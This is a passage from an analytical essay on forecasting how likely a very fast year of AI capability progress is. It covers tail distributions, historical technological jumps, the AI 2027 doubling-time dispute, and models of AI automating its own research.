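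Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had debated Hanson on the same blog a decade earlier, offered AlphaGo Zero as a counterexample. It learned the board game Go without using human games and soon surpassed programs that had used them. Yudkowsky took the speed of that gain as evidence that an AI system need not rebuild human knowledge piece by piece, and that very fast progress doesn't require an AI that improves itself. Hanson replied that one big advance, like one large earthquake, shouldn't much change anyone's estimate of how sizes are distributed. He accepted that two big advances in a row would be stronger evidence.

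In terms of the arrival model, Hanson argues for a small step size and Yudkowsky for a large one, but neither gave a step size on any index.

Hanson proposed a test. If machine learning is lumpier than other fields, a few of its papers should collect an unusually large share of citations. Earlier research had found that when each paper's citations are divided by the average for its field and year, most fields follow nearly the same curve, so Hanson expected machine learning to follow it too. He later noted a possible flaw in the test, though he thought it unlikely. Citations might depend only on how a paper ranks within its field, and the curve would then look the same however large the best advances were.

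The test compares AI with other fields, but it can't show that either is smooth. The shared curve is roughly lognormal, which means a few values are very large. Suppose ECI steps were lognormal, with an average of 1.8 points and a standard deviation of 1 in their logarithm. Half of all steps would add less than 1.1 points, and steps of more than 5 points would account for only 31% of progress. Hanson would be right that most of the value lies in small steps, but the variance of yearly gains would be as large as if all progress came in equal 5-point steps.

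A commenter on Hanson's post objected that small steps in research can produce a large jump in results. Many of the improvements that led to the first nuclear bomb added nothing to its explosive yield on their own, but together they raised it from zero to 22 kilotons. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses a similar observation to argue that overall jumps are unlikely. When several subproblems all need solving, a sudden advance on one leaves the others as bottlenecks. When solutions can replace each other, progress on them is partly independent, so the total varies less. Both arguments can be right, because bottlenecks delay the gain from most advances until the last one is solved, and then the gain arrives all at once. The ECI probably hides some of this effect because it combines many benchmarks, which are unlikely to have the same last bottleneck.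 The DeepMind report also warns that a large enough change of paradigm could create new subproblems and a different rate of progress.

AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* records a more qualified version of his view, in which most innovation consists of little things, with occasional bigger ones. Hanson also thought then that human-level AI was at least a century away, partly because he expected little lumpiness and therefore plenty of warning. Small steps imply steady progress, but that progress can still be fast. If 1-point steps arrived 30 times a year, the index would gain 30 points in an average year without any jump.

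In *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023), Hanson calls three things rare: very lumpy advances, technologies that improve abilities broadly, and powerful technologies that one project keeps secret for a long time. A reader replied that the first two are probably correlated, because an AI able to improve itself would bring both. If each of the three has a 10% chance, multiplying the probabilities gives a 0.1% chance of all three. But if the first two always occur together and the third is independent of them, the chance is 1%.

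Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, show how much the step size can matter when AI speeds up its own research. In their model, improvements arrive faster as capability grows, and capability eventually becomes infinite, a point they call the explosion. They give every version the same initial average growth rate and change only the size of each improvement:

| Size of each improvement | Average time to explosion | Chance of explosion within 12 months |
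|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.7 months | about 1 in 8 trillion |
| 10% | 17.0 months | 0.7% |
| 100% (a doubling) | 19.0 months | 14% |
| 900% (a tenfold increase) | 25.2 months | 20% |

Larger steps make an early explosion more likely, even though they also make the average date later. With tenfold improvements, a few early arrivals are enough for an explosion, but a run of late ones can delay it for years. Li and colleagues say that these numbers are not forecasts and that the chances of an early explosion depend on how one defines equal pace. They add that step size doesn't correspond directly to anything measurable, and that what counts as one idea is a modelling choice.

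### David Roodman's random model of world growth

More ambitiously, *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) tries to use one process for both the average growth of the whole world economy and its variability. It uses a series for gross world product, the total value of what humanity produces in a year. The series starts in 10,000 BCE with $1.6 billion, which assumes 4 million people living on $400 a year each in 1990 dollars, and ends in 2019 with $73.6 trillion. Over that span growth was faster than exponential, because the world economy tended to grow faster as it got larger.

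His technical paper, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, summarises the model informally as

$$\text{growth rate}=a\,y^{B}+\delta+\varepsilon$$

Here *y* is gross world product, *a* sets the overall pace, $\delta$ covers steady gains or losses from outside the process, and $\varepsilon$ is a random shock at each instant. The exponent *B* measures how strongly growth depends on the size of the economy. Roodman estimates *B* at 0.55 (standard error 0.05), so each doubling of output multiplies the first term by about 1.46.

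Feedback of this kind ties variability to growth because it amplifies luck. A good century leaves a larger economy, which grows faster in the next one. Without shocks and with $\delta$ at zero, output would become infinite after a time

$$t_c=\frac{y_0^{-B}}{aB}$$

where $y_0$ is the starting level. An economy that is 10% larger reaches that point 5% sooner. This is about 500 years when the date is 10,000 years away, but only 17 months when it is 28 years away. In one of Roodman's simulations from 10,000 BCE output explodes by 3000 BCE, while in others it hasn't done so by 5000 CE. Starting from 2019 instead, the median date is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way.

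Roodman runs 10,000 simulated histories, each with slightly different parameters, to get a predictive distribution. This distribution doesn't account for the chance that the equation itself is wrong. That omission matters a great deal here, because the fitted model gives a probability of only about 1 in 10⁶⁹ that output will never become infinite, although physics rules out infinite output.

Roodman also tested the model on history by fitting it only to data before a given date and checking how well it predicted the next observation. If the model were right, the 14 outcomes should have been scattered evenly across the predicted percentiles. The outcomes for 1820, 1870 and 1913 were all above the 90th percentile, so the model underestimated growth during the industrial revolution. If the outcomes were independent, the probability of three such results in a row somewhere among 14 would be only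 about 1%. Since 1990, four outcomes in a row have been low, as growth has been slower and steadier than the model predicted. Roodman concludes that the model isn't flexible enough for changes as large and sudden as the industrial revolution.

Income per person in the leading economies has grown at a roughly constant rate for 150 years. Davidson (2021) discusses an explanation for this in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* For most of the past 10,000 years, more output supported more people, who produced more ideas and more output. As countries grew richer, families began to have fewer children, which weakened this feedback. If this account is correct, a relationship estimated over many centuries broke down when one of its causes changed, and even a very long record gave a misleading probability for the period that followed.

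Roodman acknowledges the conflict with recent data but thinks that steady growth needs explaining too. He argues that standard economic theory produces constant growth only if economists build it in by assumption. One proposed source is steady population growth, but American population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s while income per person kept growing at about 1.7%. He therefore doesn't treat the past two centuries as proof that growth will stay steady. He doesn't expect infinite output in 2047 either. He takes that result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than its recent record suggests, and that collapse is as possible as further acceleration.

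## Choosing the tail and checking it against past jumps

The mean and variance of yearly gains limit the chance of a 30-point year, but they don't determine it. Suppose the mean is 15 points and the variance is 75. If half of all years gain 6.3 points and the other half 23.7, the index never gains 30 in a year. If a quarter of years gain exactly 30 and the rest gain 10, the chance is 25%. Both patterns have the same mean and variance. No pattern with that mean and variance can give more than 25%, because for any distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $K^2$,

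$$P(X\ge \mu+k)\le\frac{K^2}{K^2+k^2}$$

To get a narrower answer, a forecaster has to assume a shape. A normal curve suits a gain that is the sum of many small independent shocks. If the influences on a year's progress multiply instead of adding, the logarithm of the gain is roughly normal, and the gain itself is lognormal. The inverse Gaussian is a lopsided curve that describes how long a random walk with drift takes to first reach a given level. Under a power law, the chance of exceeding a threshold falls as a fixed power of the threshold. One power law has exactly the mean and variance of this example:

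$$P(X\ge x)=\left(\frac{10}{x}\right)^3\quad\text{for } x\ge 10$$

The table compares these curves, along with the gamma distribution from earlier sections, all with a mean of 15 and a variance of 75.

| Shape | At least 30 points | At least 45 points | At least 60 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4.2% | 0.03% | 1 in 10 million |
| Gamma | 6.2% | 0.6% | 0.05% |
| Inverse Gaussian | 6.2% | 1.0% | 0.17% |
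| Lognormal | 5.9% | 1.0% | 0.22% |
| Power law | 3.7% | 1.1% | 0.46% |

For a 30-point year, the shape of the tail hardly matters. The power law has the heaviest tail but gives the lowest chance, because it puts more probability far out and so has to put less at moderate distances to keep the same variance. At 60 points, it gives a chance about 45,000 times that of the normal curve. The choice of tail therefore matters more when planning for a year at four times the usual pace than for one at double.

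Yearly gains can't show which shape of tail is right, because the normal curve and the power law differ clearly only above about 45 points, and even under the power law such a year comes about once in 90 years. With so little data, uncertainty about the volatility matters more than the shape. The Student *t* calculation for the years ending in March assumes normal shocks, but it still gives a 2.2% chance of a 60-point year, ten times the lognormal figure, because three gains can't rule out a very large true volatility. Checking the tail requires other evidence, such as the sizes of individual improvements or the history of other technologies.

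### The dispute over AI 2027's doubling times

The choice of curve became controversial in *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), the forecast behind the *AI 2027* scenario. It estimated when a leading AI company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer does, much faster and more cheaply. One version of the model extends the trend in time horizons. The other starts when AI roughly matches the best humans on RE-Bench and adds the time needed to close the remaining gaps between the benchmark and real work.

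Both versions describe the doubling time of the time horizon with a lognormal distribution. The 80% interval is 2.5 to 9 months for the current doubling time and 0.5 to 18 months for the doubling time once AI has mastered RE-Bench. Lifland and Jurkovic widened the second interval because the trend might have changed by then and because they were extrapolating on a different mix of tasks. They also thought simply extending the trend would overshoot their milestone, which was a reason to shorten the doubling time.

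A critic argued in an online discussion that a lognormal is the wrong curve for doubling times because it greatly exaggerates the chance of extremely short ones compared with an inverse Gaussian of the same mean and variance. One of the forecast's authors replied that the two curves looked very similar when plotted.

For the current doubling time, the choice between a lognormal and an inverse Gaussian makes little difference. With a mean of 5.4 months and a standard deviation of 2.9 months, the lognormal gives a 4.2% chance of a doubling time under two months, and the inverse Gaussian gives 4.1%. The lognormal's chance of a doubling time under one month is nearly three times the inverse Gaussian's, but it is still only 0.09%.

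The wider distribution has a mean of 8.0 months and a standard deviation of 19.6, and here the two curves do differ:

| Doubling time shorter than | Lognormal | Inverse Gaussian |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 0.7% | 0.03% |
| 1 week | 3.8% | 2.6% |
| Half a month | 10% | 12% |
| 1 month | 22% | 29% |
| 2 months | 39% | 49% |

(In these rows, a month is 30 days and a week is a quarter of a month.) As the critic said, a doubling time under three days is 22 times as likely under the lognormal as under the inverse Gaussian. But for thresholds above about ten days, the inverse Gaussian gives more weight to fast progress. Its median is 2.1 months, compared with 3 for the lognormal. The critic later accepted that only the wider distribution was a problem, and that the matching inverse Gaussian had a similar 80% interval, 0.44 to 18.7 months.

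The critic's stronger argument was that the wide distribution gets its fast doublings from noise. If the number of doublings follows a random walk with trend $\mu$ and volatility $K$, the time to gain one doubling follows an inverse Gaussian with mean $1/\mu$ and variance $K^2/\mu^3$. The narrower distribution then implies a trend of 2.2 doublings a year with a volatility of 0.8, while the wider one implies a trend of only 1.5 with a volatility of 3.0. On the wider distribution's random walk, the time horizon would have a 31% chance of shrinking in any given year, and most very quick doublings would be due to chance. The critic compared this to increasing the noise in a model of share prices and then concluding that some companies have enormous potential.

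But Lifland and Jurkovic's distribution describes uncertainty about the trend, not noise in the wait for one doubling. In each simulated future, the first doubling time sets the pace for the later ones, which take the same time, 10% less or 10% more. This answers the objection to the lognormal's shape, because uncertainty about a trend need not follow an inverse Gaussian. However, it makes the lognormal's width harder to defend. A 10% chance of a doubling time under half a month means a 10% chance of starting at more than 24 doublings a year, while the fastest METR trend that Lifland and Jurkovic cite is about five a year.

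Matching the mean and variance also doesn't determine whether a correction should make the forecast earlier or later. In the forecast's central case, the time horizon must double about five times after AI masters RE-Bench, from 2.7 hours to 89. This takes 15 months at the lognormal's median doubling time and 10.5 months at the median of the matching inverse Gaussian. If the inverse Gaussian keeps the mean of 8 months but has the same relative spread as the narrower distribution, its median is 7 months and the five doublings take almost three years. The critic expected that reducing the spread would make the forecast later but more believable, because the original model gave too much weight to a superhuman coder existing already or arriving almost immediately.

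In May 2025 Lifland revised both versions of the model and credited the critic Peter Johnson with suggesting or inspiring every change. His median for a superhuman coder moved from August 2027 to February 2029 in the version that extends time horizons, and from December 2028 to March 2030 in the other. He made seven changes, but kept the lognormal. The largest change was a better treatment of diminishing returns to research, which accounted for 13 months in one version and 8 in the other. Nobody appears to have published the effect of changing the curve alone.

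Later revisions moved the forecast further. The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* reports that the median of the time-horizon version moved to November 2029 once all the problems pointed out by Johnson and another critic, titotal, were fixed. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced the old model and moved the median for full automation of coding by roughly three to five years, mainly by modelling AI's contribution to AI research differently. The *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) reduced the chance of very fast takeoffs, because developers need to train models before they benefit from better software. These revisions suggest that a model's structure can matter more than the shape of one curve inside it.

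### Record improvements in speedrunning and machine learning

Individual improvements provide far more data on the tail than yearly totals do. Erdil and Sevilla (2023), in *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, began with speedrunning, in which players try to finish a video game as quickly as possible. Speedrunners keep careful records and break them often. The data cover 1,731 world records in 25 categories, each a particular game with its own rules. For machine learning, Erdil and Sevilla collected 1,552 record improvements on 435 benchmarks, up to November 2021.

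In both fields, improvements tend to shrink as records accumulate. For machine learning, Erdil and Sevilla convert each error rate $R$ into log-odds, $\ln\frac{R}{1-R}$. If $I_t$ is the fall in log-odds at the *t*-th improvement on a benchmark, their model is

$$\ln I_t=\alpha+\beta\ln t+\varepsilon_t$$

where $\varepsilon_t$ is a normal random error. Each benchmark has its own $\alpha$, which sets the size of its early improvements, but Erdil and Sevilla assume that these values come from a common distribution. A benchmark with only three or four records can therefore borrow information from the others. All benchmarks share the same $\beta$, estimated at −0.57.

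On a typical benchmark, the first improvement would cut an error rate of 20% to about 17%. The tenth is about a quarter as large, and would cut the same 20% only to about 19%. The power law in the paper's title describes how the typical improvement shrinks as the number of past records grows. It doesn't mean that the sizes of improvements have a power-law tail. They vary lognormally around the typical size.

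The standard deviation of $\varepsilon_t$ is about 1, so 95% of improvements fall between roughly a seventh of the expected size and seven times it. In the data, the model was off by a factor of 7.4 about 2% of the time, as a normal $\varepsilon_t$ would predict. Erdil and Sevilla conclude that an improvement ten times the usual size happens at most about once in 50 improvements. Such an improvement at the start of a typical benchmark would cut the error rate from 20% to 3% in one step.

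The model was tested by leaving out the last improvement on each of 254 benchmarks and predicting its size. Its average error was 16.9%, compared with 24.0% for a baseline that always predicts no improvement. The baseline was bound to do badly, because every test case was an improvement. A version in which improvements shrink exponentially did almost as well, with an error of 17.3%, so the benchmarks can't show that the decline follows a power law.

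The speedrunning tests were harder. When Erdil and Sevilla forecast records eight weeks ahead, predicting no change was often nearly right, but their method still reduced the average error from 4.0% to 3.2%. When they predicted only the size of the next improvement, their method did slightly better than a moving average of past improvements, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

They also ruled out the possibility that the records were just lucky draws from a fixed distribution. In that case, a record in the top 10% would take about ten attempts to beat, and waiting times would grow by a factor of about 2.7 with each record. In both fields, waiting times grew slowly or not at all, so the attempts must have been getting better or more frequent.

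These results apply to the ECI because its formula makes capability proportional to the log-odds of a benchmark score, so an improvement in log-odds corresponds to a number of ECI points. Suppose the ECI rises in about eight steps a year, which average 1.8 points and follow a lognormal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 in their logarithm. The chance that at least one step in a given year adds 30 points or more is about 0.4%. The chance that the year's steps add up to at least 30 points is about 6%, so most gains of that size would come from several large steps in the same year.

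The data end in 2021, so they miss reasoning models and most of the recent growth in AI. Progress since then fits the once-in-50 estimate. Even o1-mini's 6.6-point step was only about two or three times the average of the 17 changes of lead since GPT-4. But if one step in 50 were ten times the usual size, there would still be a 71% chance of seeing none in 17 steps. In Yin and Wang's larger dataset of AI algorithms, records come in bursts, which makes several large improvements in one year more likely than if they were independent.

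Recent progress fits the model less well in other ways. The ECI's pace roughly doubled in 2024, even though improvements on a single benchmark may shrink. An index that keeps adding harder benchmarks doesn't have to slow down when progress on the older ones does. Erdil and Sevilla also left trend breaks out of their model, because only a few of the 25 speedrunning categories had one and none clearly had two. The once-in-50 estimate therefore covers unusually large steps on an existing trend, but not the chance that a new trend begins.

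### Jumps in the history of technology

AI Impacts searched for jumps over a much longer period, in 37 technological trends ranging from the height of buildings to the temperature at which materials superconduct (Grace 2020, *Discontinuous progress in history*). For each new data point, the team extended the earlier trend as a straight line or an exponential and calculated how many years of progress at the past rate the new point represented.

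Ten events were clearly worth more than a century of earlier progress. They include the first nuclear weapons, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic and the first two transatlantic telegraph cables. Five more were clearly worth between ten and a hundred years. Another 48 departed from the best-guess trend by at least ten years, and often by a hundred, but the earlier data were too noisy or sparse for Grace to call them clear jumps.

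The team deliberately looked for jumps, offering a bounty for suggestions in 2015, and many trends entered the study because someone thought they might contain one. About a third of the trends had at least one jump worth over a century, but Grace describes this share as at best an upper bound for an arbitrary trend. Of the 15 clear jumps of at least ten years, 10 exceeded a hundred years, compared with one in a thousand under the cubic power law in the first table. Selection and the difficulty of recognising smaller jumps probably explain much of the difference, so these counts are a poor guide to the shape of the tail.

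A jump's size also depends heavily on the curve used to extend the trend. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship launched in the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It was some 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend. But warships had been growing faster than exponentially, and the ship was only 11 to 13 years ahead of a hyperbola fitted to their sizes. Likewise, an AI score that looks like a jump from a straight line may lie close to an accelerating curve.

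The study gives very different yearly probabilities of a large, clear jump depending on whether we count by year or by improvement. Each trend had 0.001 such jumps a year on average, or a 0.1% yearly chance. But 1.4% of new data points were such jumps. If the ECI record improves about six times a year and each new record has a 1.4% chance of being a large, clear jump, the yearly chance is about 8%, roughly 80 times higher. The historical data aren't enough to tell whether jumps depend on time or on the number of improvements, and improvements come much faster in AI than they did in bridge-building.

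Neither figure gives the chance of a 30-point year, which would take only about one extra year of progress. The smallest jump in the study is ten years of progress. Most of the trends also moved slowly for long periods. The tallest structures took seven thousand years to grow from 5 metres to 13, before the Egyptians built a pyramid of 62.5 metres. When a trend is that slow, even a moderate advance can equal centuries of progress at the earlier rate.

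The study is more useful for showing when jumps happen. Counting less clear jumps, trends in product features, such as the size of ships, averaged 4.6 jumps each, while all other trends averaged 0.7. Few people may have cared much about some of these features. In the First World War, for example, Germany sacrificed accuracy and payload to frighten Parisians with the Paris Gun, which fired shells to a record altitude. Developers work hard to raise the abilities that the ECI measures, which is some reason to expect fewer jumps from sudden interest in a neglected goal.

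Some jumps were also predictable from a trend on another measure. Aeroplanes became faster year by year, but they couldn't compete with ships for the Atlantic record until they had enough range to cross. By then they were about four times as fast as ships. Someone could have predicted this jump from the speed and range of aeroplanes, but not from the Atlantic record alone. Someone forecasting AI progress might likewise track promising methods that are still too unreliable or expensive to produce a record score.

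The rate of progress changed sharply in fifteen of the trends, and in fourteen of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. The arrival of reasoning models fits the pattern, since the ECI jumped and then rose more steeply. If the pattern is real, a large jump should also raise a forecaster's estimate of the next year's progress.

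The two AI trends in the study, chess performance and image recognition, had no substantial jumps. AI Impacts says in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* that no argument has convinced it to expect large jumps more often in AI than in technology generally, though it considers the question open. It based its view that such jumps are extremely rare on a less complete search. Grace later wrote that they were more common than she had thought, though still not that common.

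### When many contributions stop being independent

Part of Google DeepMind's case for smooth overall progress is that the ups and downs of separate contributions, such as better chips, data and training methods, partly cancel. How much they cancel depends on how independent they are.

Suppose 25 contributions each add 0.6 points a year on average, with a standard deviation of 1 point. Together they add 15 points. If every pair has a correlation $\rho$, the variance of the total is

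$$25\,(1+24\rho)$$

With no correlation, the standard deviation is 5 points, and on a normal curve the chance of a 30-point year is 0.13%. A correlation of only 0.1 raises the standard deviation to 9.2 and the chance to 5.2%, about 40 times as high. Small correlations matter this much because 25 contributions form 300 pairs, and each correlated pair adds to the variance. AI has several sources of correlation. A large increase in spending pays for chips, data and researchers together, and more computing power lets researchers test every kind of idea faster.

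A new paradigm can have the same effect even if nothing like it appears in past data. Suppose the 25 contributions are independent in ordinary years, but each year has a 3% chance of a discovery that improves most of them together and adds 20 points. The chance of a 30-point year rises from 0.13% to 2.7%. A forecaster who measured the correlation over five years would have an 86% chance of seeing no such discovery, and might conclude that progress is very smooth.

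The DeepMind report allows for a new paradigm, so the disagreement is mainly about how likely one is. Some people argue that intelligence may depend on one fairly simple algorithm, which would improve many abilities as soon as someone found it. AI Impacts calls this argument weak because people have invented many simple things before and jumps have still been rare. Intelligence would have to be an unusually simple invention for the argument to work.

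Even a new paradigm may arrive gradually, since the first version of an idea usually works badly and researchers test it on small models before large ones. Reasoning models were arguably the largest public breakthrough of their time, and OpenAI had a prototype in November 2023, ten months before it released o1-preview. The change may have been fairly smooth inside the company, even though public scores jumped. A forecaster who uses released models should therefore expect somewhat more sudden progress than the developers experience.

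### Judgemental estimates of a breakthrough

Past scores are little guide to new paradigms, so some people estimate the chance by judgment. One participant in an online debate gave about a 10% chance to an algorithmic breakthrough that takes place over a month and leads to very powerful AI from a starting point well below it. The same person gave about 40%, with a lot of uncertainty, to a less sudden possibility, in which a change of paradigm or algorithms, invented within a year, makes progress substantially faster, perhaps for a short period, and very powerful AI then emerges.

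These probabilities describe how very powerful AI might eventually arrive, whether in 2027 or 2040, and aren't chances for any particular year. Someone who read them as yearly probabilities would expect a month-long breakthrough about once a decade, which the participant didn't claim. The 40% also needn't involve a 30-point year, because three months of substantially faster progress might add only a few extra points.

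Another estimate from these debates is easier to compare with the ECI. It gives a 10% chance that, before AI can fully automate AI research, a sudden paradigm shift or burst of algorithmic progress will produce a jump worth at least two years of overall AI progress. The chance of such a jump at any time before AI far surpasses humans is about 20%. Two years of progress at the current trend is 28 to 30 ECI points, so the jump would produce a 30-point year almost by itself.

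The yearly chance depends on how long full automation takes. If the risk is the same every year, a 10% total corresponds to about 3.5% a year over three years, 2.1% over five and 1.0% over ten. All of these are higher than the 0.4% chance of a single 30-point step if steps are lognormal. The higher figures reflect a belief that future paradigm shifts could be larger than any in the recent record, partly because researchers now have far more computing power to exploit a new idea.

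These estimates come from people who know the field well but give few calculations, and the person who estimated the chance of a two-year jump calls it "plausible but unlikely". The estimates still cover a possibility that the volatility of past ECI gains can't measure. It seems reasonable to add about 1 percentage point for it, which raises the chance of a 30-point year from about 5% to about 6%. Adding the full 2% or 3% would probably count some of the same risk twice, because the 5% estimate already includes weight on the Student *t* distribution's heavy tail.

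## Allowing for AI that speeds up AI research

AI systems already write code and run experiments for the companies that develop them. If this help becomes strong enough, each better model will let its developers build the next one sooner. Past volatility is a poor guide to how likely this is, because AI contributed little to research in most of the years the data cover.

Suppose AI made progress 5% faster in a year when the ECI gained 14 points. That would account for about 0.7 of those points, too little to detect when chance alone moves yearly gains by 3 to 9 points. If AI later tripled the rate of progress, it would add 28 points to the usual 14. Even a careful estimate of volatility from past gains would not have revealed that possibility.

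A forecaster can instead treat strong feedback as a second scenario. If *p* is the probability that strong feedback operates during the forecast year, the total probability of a fast year is

$$P=(1-p)\,b+p\,q$$

Here *b*, the baseline tail, is the chance of a fast year without strong feedback, and *q* is the chance with strong feedback.

Take the baseline of 8.4% from the model in which 5-point improvements arrive at a constant rate of three a year, and let *p* be 10% and *q* be 60%. The total is 0.9 × 8.4% + 0.1 × 60%, or about 14%. These inputs only illustrate the formula and aren't estimates.

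The total depends mostly on *p*. Each extra percentage point of *p* adds about half a point to the total, which is 8.9% if *p* is 1% and 24% if *p* is 30%. Halving the baseline to 4.2% only lowers the total from 14% to 10%. The five tail shapes compared earlier gave chances of a 30-point year between 3.7% and 6.2%, whereas well-informed people could easily disagree about *p* by a factor of ten.

Raising the trend a little to allow for feedback understates the chance of very fast progress. Suppose the index normally gains 14 points a year with a standard deviation of 8, and would gain 40 on average with strong feedback. If *p*, the probability of strong feedback, is 10%, the average over both scenarios is 16.6 points. A single normal curve with that average and the same standard deviation gives a 4.7% chance of gaining at least 30 points in a year. Calculating the chance in each scenario and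 weighting the two by their probabilities gives 11%.

The conditional chance *q* depends on how strong the feedback is and when in the year it starts. If the pace triples from 14 points a year on a random day, and nothing else varies, the index gains 30 points only if that day falls in the first five months, which has a 43% chance. If the pace quadruples, the chance is 62%. A *q* of 60% is therefore a strong assumption, because it requires AI progress to become roughly four times as fast at some point in the year.

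### Diminishing returns and the parameter *r*

Better AI means more research effort, but the easiest discoveries come first, so each improvement takes more effort than the last. Whether progress speeds up depends on which effect is larger. Eth and Davidson (2025) illustrate this in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* with a fixed stock of computers that can run one AI researcher, who writes one paper a month.

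After two papers, the AI runs twice as efficiently, so the same computers can run two researchers. Suppose the next doubling of efficiency takes six papers, and the one after that takes 18. Two researchers need 3 months for the six papers, and four researchers need 4.5 months for the 18. Progress slows even though the number of researchers keeps doubling.

If each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the one before, the first doubling still takes 2 months, but the second takes 1.5 months and the third about 1.1. Infinitely many doublings would fit into 8 months, although physical limits would slow progress long before that. Doublings speed up when each takes less than twice as many papers as the one before, slow down when each takes more than twice as many, and keep a steady exponential pace when each takes exactly twice as many.

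Growth economists describe the same contest with an equation for software capability *A* and research effort *E*:

$$\frac{dA}{dt}=c\,A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

The exponent $\lambda$ measures how much progress speeds up when more researchers work at the same time, $\beta$ measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find, and *c* is a constant. If AI does all the research on fixed hardware, effort is proportional to *A*, and the growth rate of software is

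$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt}\;\propto\;A^{\lambda-\beta}=A^{\beta(r-1)},\qquad r=\frac{\lambda}{\beta}$$

The returns parameter *r* is the number of doublings of software capability per doubling of cumulative research effort. For example, when $\lambda=1$, the equation makes $A^{\beta}$ rise in proportion to cumulative effort, so each doubling of effort eventually brings $1/\beta$ doublings of software. Each doubling of software takes less time than the last if *r* is above 1, and more time if *r* is below 1.

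Eth and Davidson calculate how fast software would improve if it took one month to double when AI first took over all the research. If *r* is 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the one before, and software still improves about 30-fold in a little under a year. If *r* is 3, each doubling takes 63% as long as the last, so the next three take 19, 12 and 7.6 days.

Progress can be fast for a year even if *r* is below 1. In another of Eth and Davidson's examples, *r* is 0.9 but software at first doubles every three days, and it doubles 30 times in the first year. AI capacity from all sources now doubles about six times a year, so that first year brings five years of progress at today's rate. The second year brings only about 1.5. A forecast of a 30-point year therefore depends heavily on how much AI speeds up research at the start.

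An *r* above 1 also doesn't guarantee a fast year. Li and colleagues take $\lambda$ = 1.40 and $\beta$ = 1.01 from a University of Cambridge working paper, which makes *r* about 1.39. If software initially doubles every 4.5 months, the equation gives 4.7 doublings in the first year, instead of 2.7 at a constant pace. If 4.5 months is close to today's pace, and hardware contributes the other half of progress at its usual rate, total progress in that year would be only about 40% faster than normal.

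Researchers estimate *r* from the years when humans did the work, by comparing the growth of software efficiency with the growth of research effort. For image recognition, Eth and Davidson cite Epoch's estimate of 1.4, with a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists other published estimates, with central values from 0.83 for computer chess to 1.89 for language models. Most of the ranges include 1.

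These estimates measure research effort by the number of researchers, whose average quality may have changed. Computing power for experiments also grew in those years. If some of the discoveries needed that growth, AI systems doing research on fixed hardware would make fewer discoveries, and the true *r* would be lower. Eth and Davidson take this objection seriously, along with the months it takes to train each new model. They answer that better algorithms have made both experiments and training runs more efficient, so both could take less time and computing power than they do now.

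### The year after full automation

Forethought simulated what would happen once AI could do all AI research, with hardware fixed. The simulation gives about a 60% chance that more than three years of progress would happen in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years would. Both figures assume that full automation has already happened, so they don't include the chance of it happening by any particular date.

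The simulation has three main uncertain inputs. The first is the initial speed-up of software progress, with a median of 8. The second is *r*, with a median of 1.2 and a range of 0.4 to 3.6. The third is how far software can improve on fixed hardware, with roughly even odds that 11 years of progress is possible. As software approaches its limit, *r* falls towards zero.

The 60% follows fairly directly from the first two inputs. Suppose software has produced half of recent AI progress and better or more plentiful hardware the other half. If hardware is fixed, software has to produce all of it. Making three years of progress in one year then requires software to improve six times as fast as usual, if *r* is 1. The median speed-up of 8 exceeds that, and the median *r* helps a little, but the margin is small.

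Ten years of progress in one year is harder because either a low *r* or the upper limit on software can prevent it. Without the limit, the chance would be about 60%. With the limit and *r* at 3.6, it would also be about 60%. If *r* stayed constant until software reached the limit, the chance would be about 33%, close to the 36% that comes from multiplying the two 60% chances. Because *r* instead falls gradually, the chance is about 20%.

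Even 20% may be too high, because the simulation assumes that a high *r* today stays above 1 until software is very close to its limit. One author considers this assumption too aggressive, because an *r* of 4 could fall below 1 after a few tenfold improvements, even if the limit were fifteen such improvements away.

Gaining 30 points on the ECI in one year would take about two years of progress at its current trend. With hardware fixed and *r* at 1, software would have to improve four times as fast as usual. If hardware keeps growing at its normal rate, software would have to improve only three times as fast. Given full automation at the start of the year, the chance of two years of progress in one must therefore be at least the simulation's 60%. The ECI might still gain less than 30 points, since it includes only models that someone has scored publicly.

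The AI Futures Model also covers the period before full automation. It simulates how AI takes over coding, then research taste (the skill of choosing directions and experiments), and then improves further without human researchers. Its developers run the equations many times with different parameter values, so the spread of results reflects their uncertainty about them. Data support some of the values, and the rest are intuitive guesses.

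In this model, better coding eventually adds little because computing power for experiments runs short. The fastest takeoffs usually happen when research taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find. In late 2025, before the revision that made very fast takeoffs less likely, one developer's settings for the model gave a 26% chance that AI would go from fully automated coding to superintelligence within a year, and a 43% chance within three years. He raised his own estimates to 30% and 60%, partly because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip design and production. Like Forethought's, these probabilities cover the period after a milestone is reached, so they can't serve as *p* in a forecast for next year.

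### Capability and efficiency in Tadepalli's model

A single measure of software capability treats many weak researchers as a substitute for one excellent researcher. Tadepalli objects that no number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's model therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks AI can do, from efficiency, how much research a given amount of computing power produces on those tasks.

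Progress has to continue on both. If efficiency improves without capability, the tasks that only humans can do become a bottleneck. If capability improves without efficiency, the company has to spread the same computing power over more tasks, and the total supply of AI labour never grows. A self-sustaining acceleration, with computing power and human staff fixed, requires both of these ratios to exceed 1:

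$$r_E=\frac{g_\nu}{g_R},\qquad r_C=\frac{k\,s\,g_h}{(1-\sigma)\,g_R}$$

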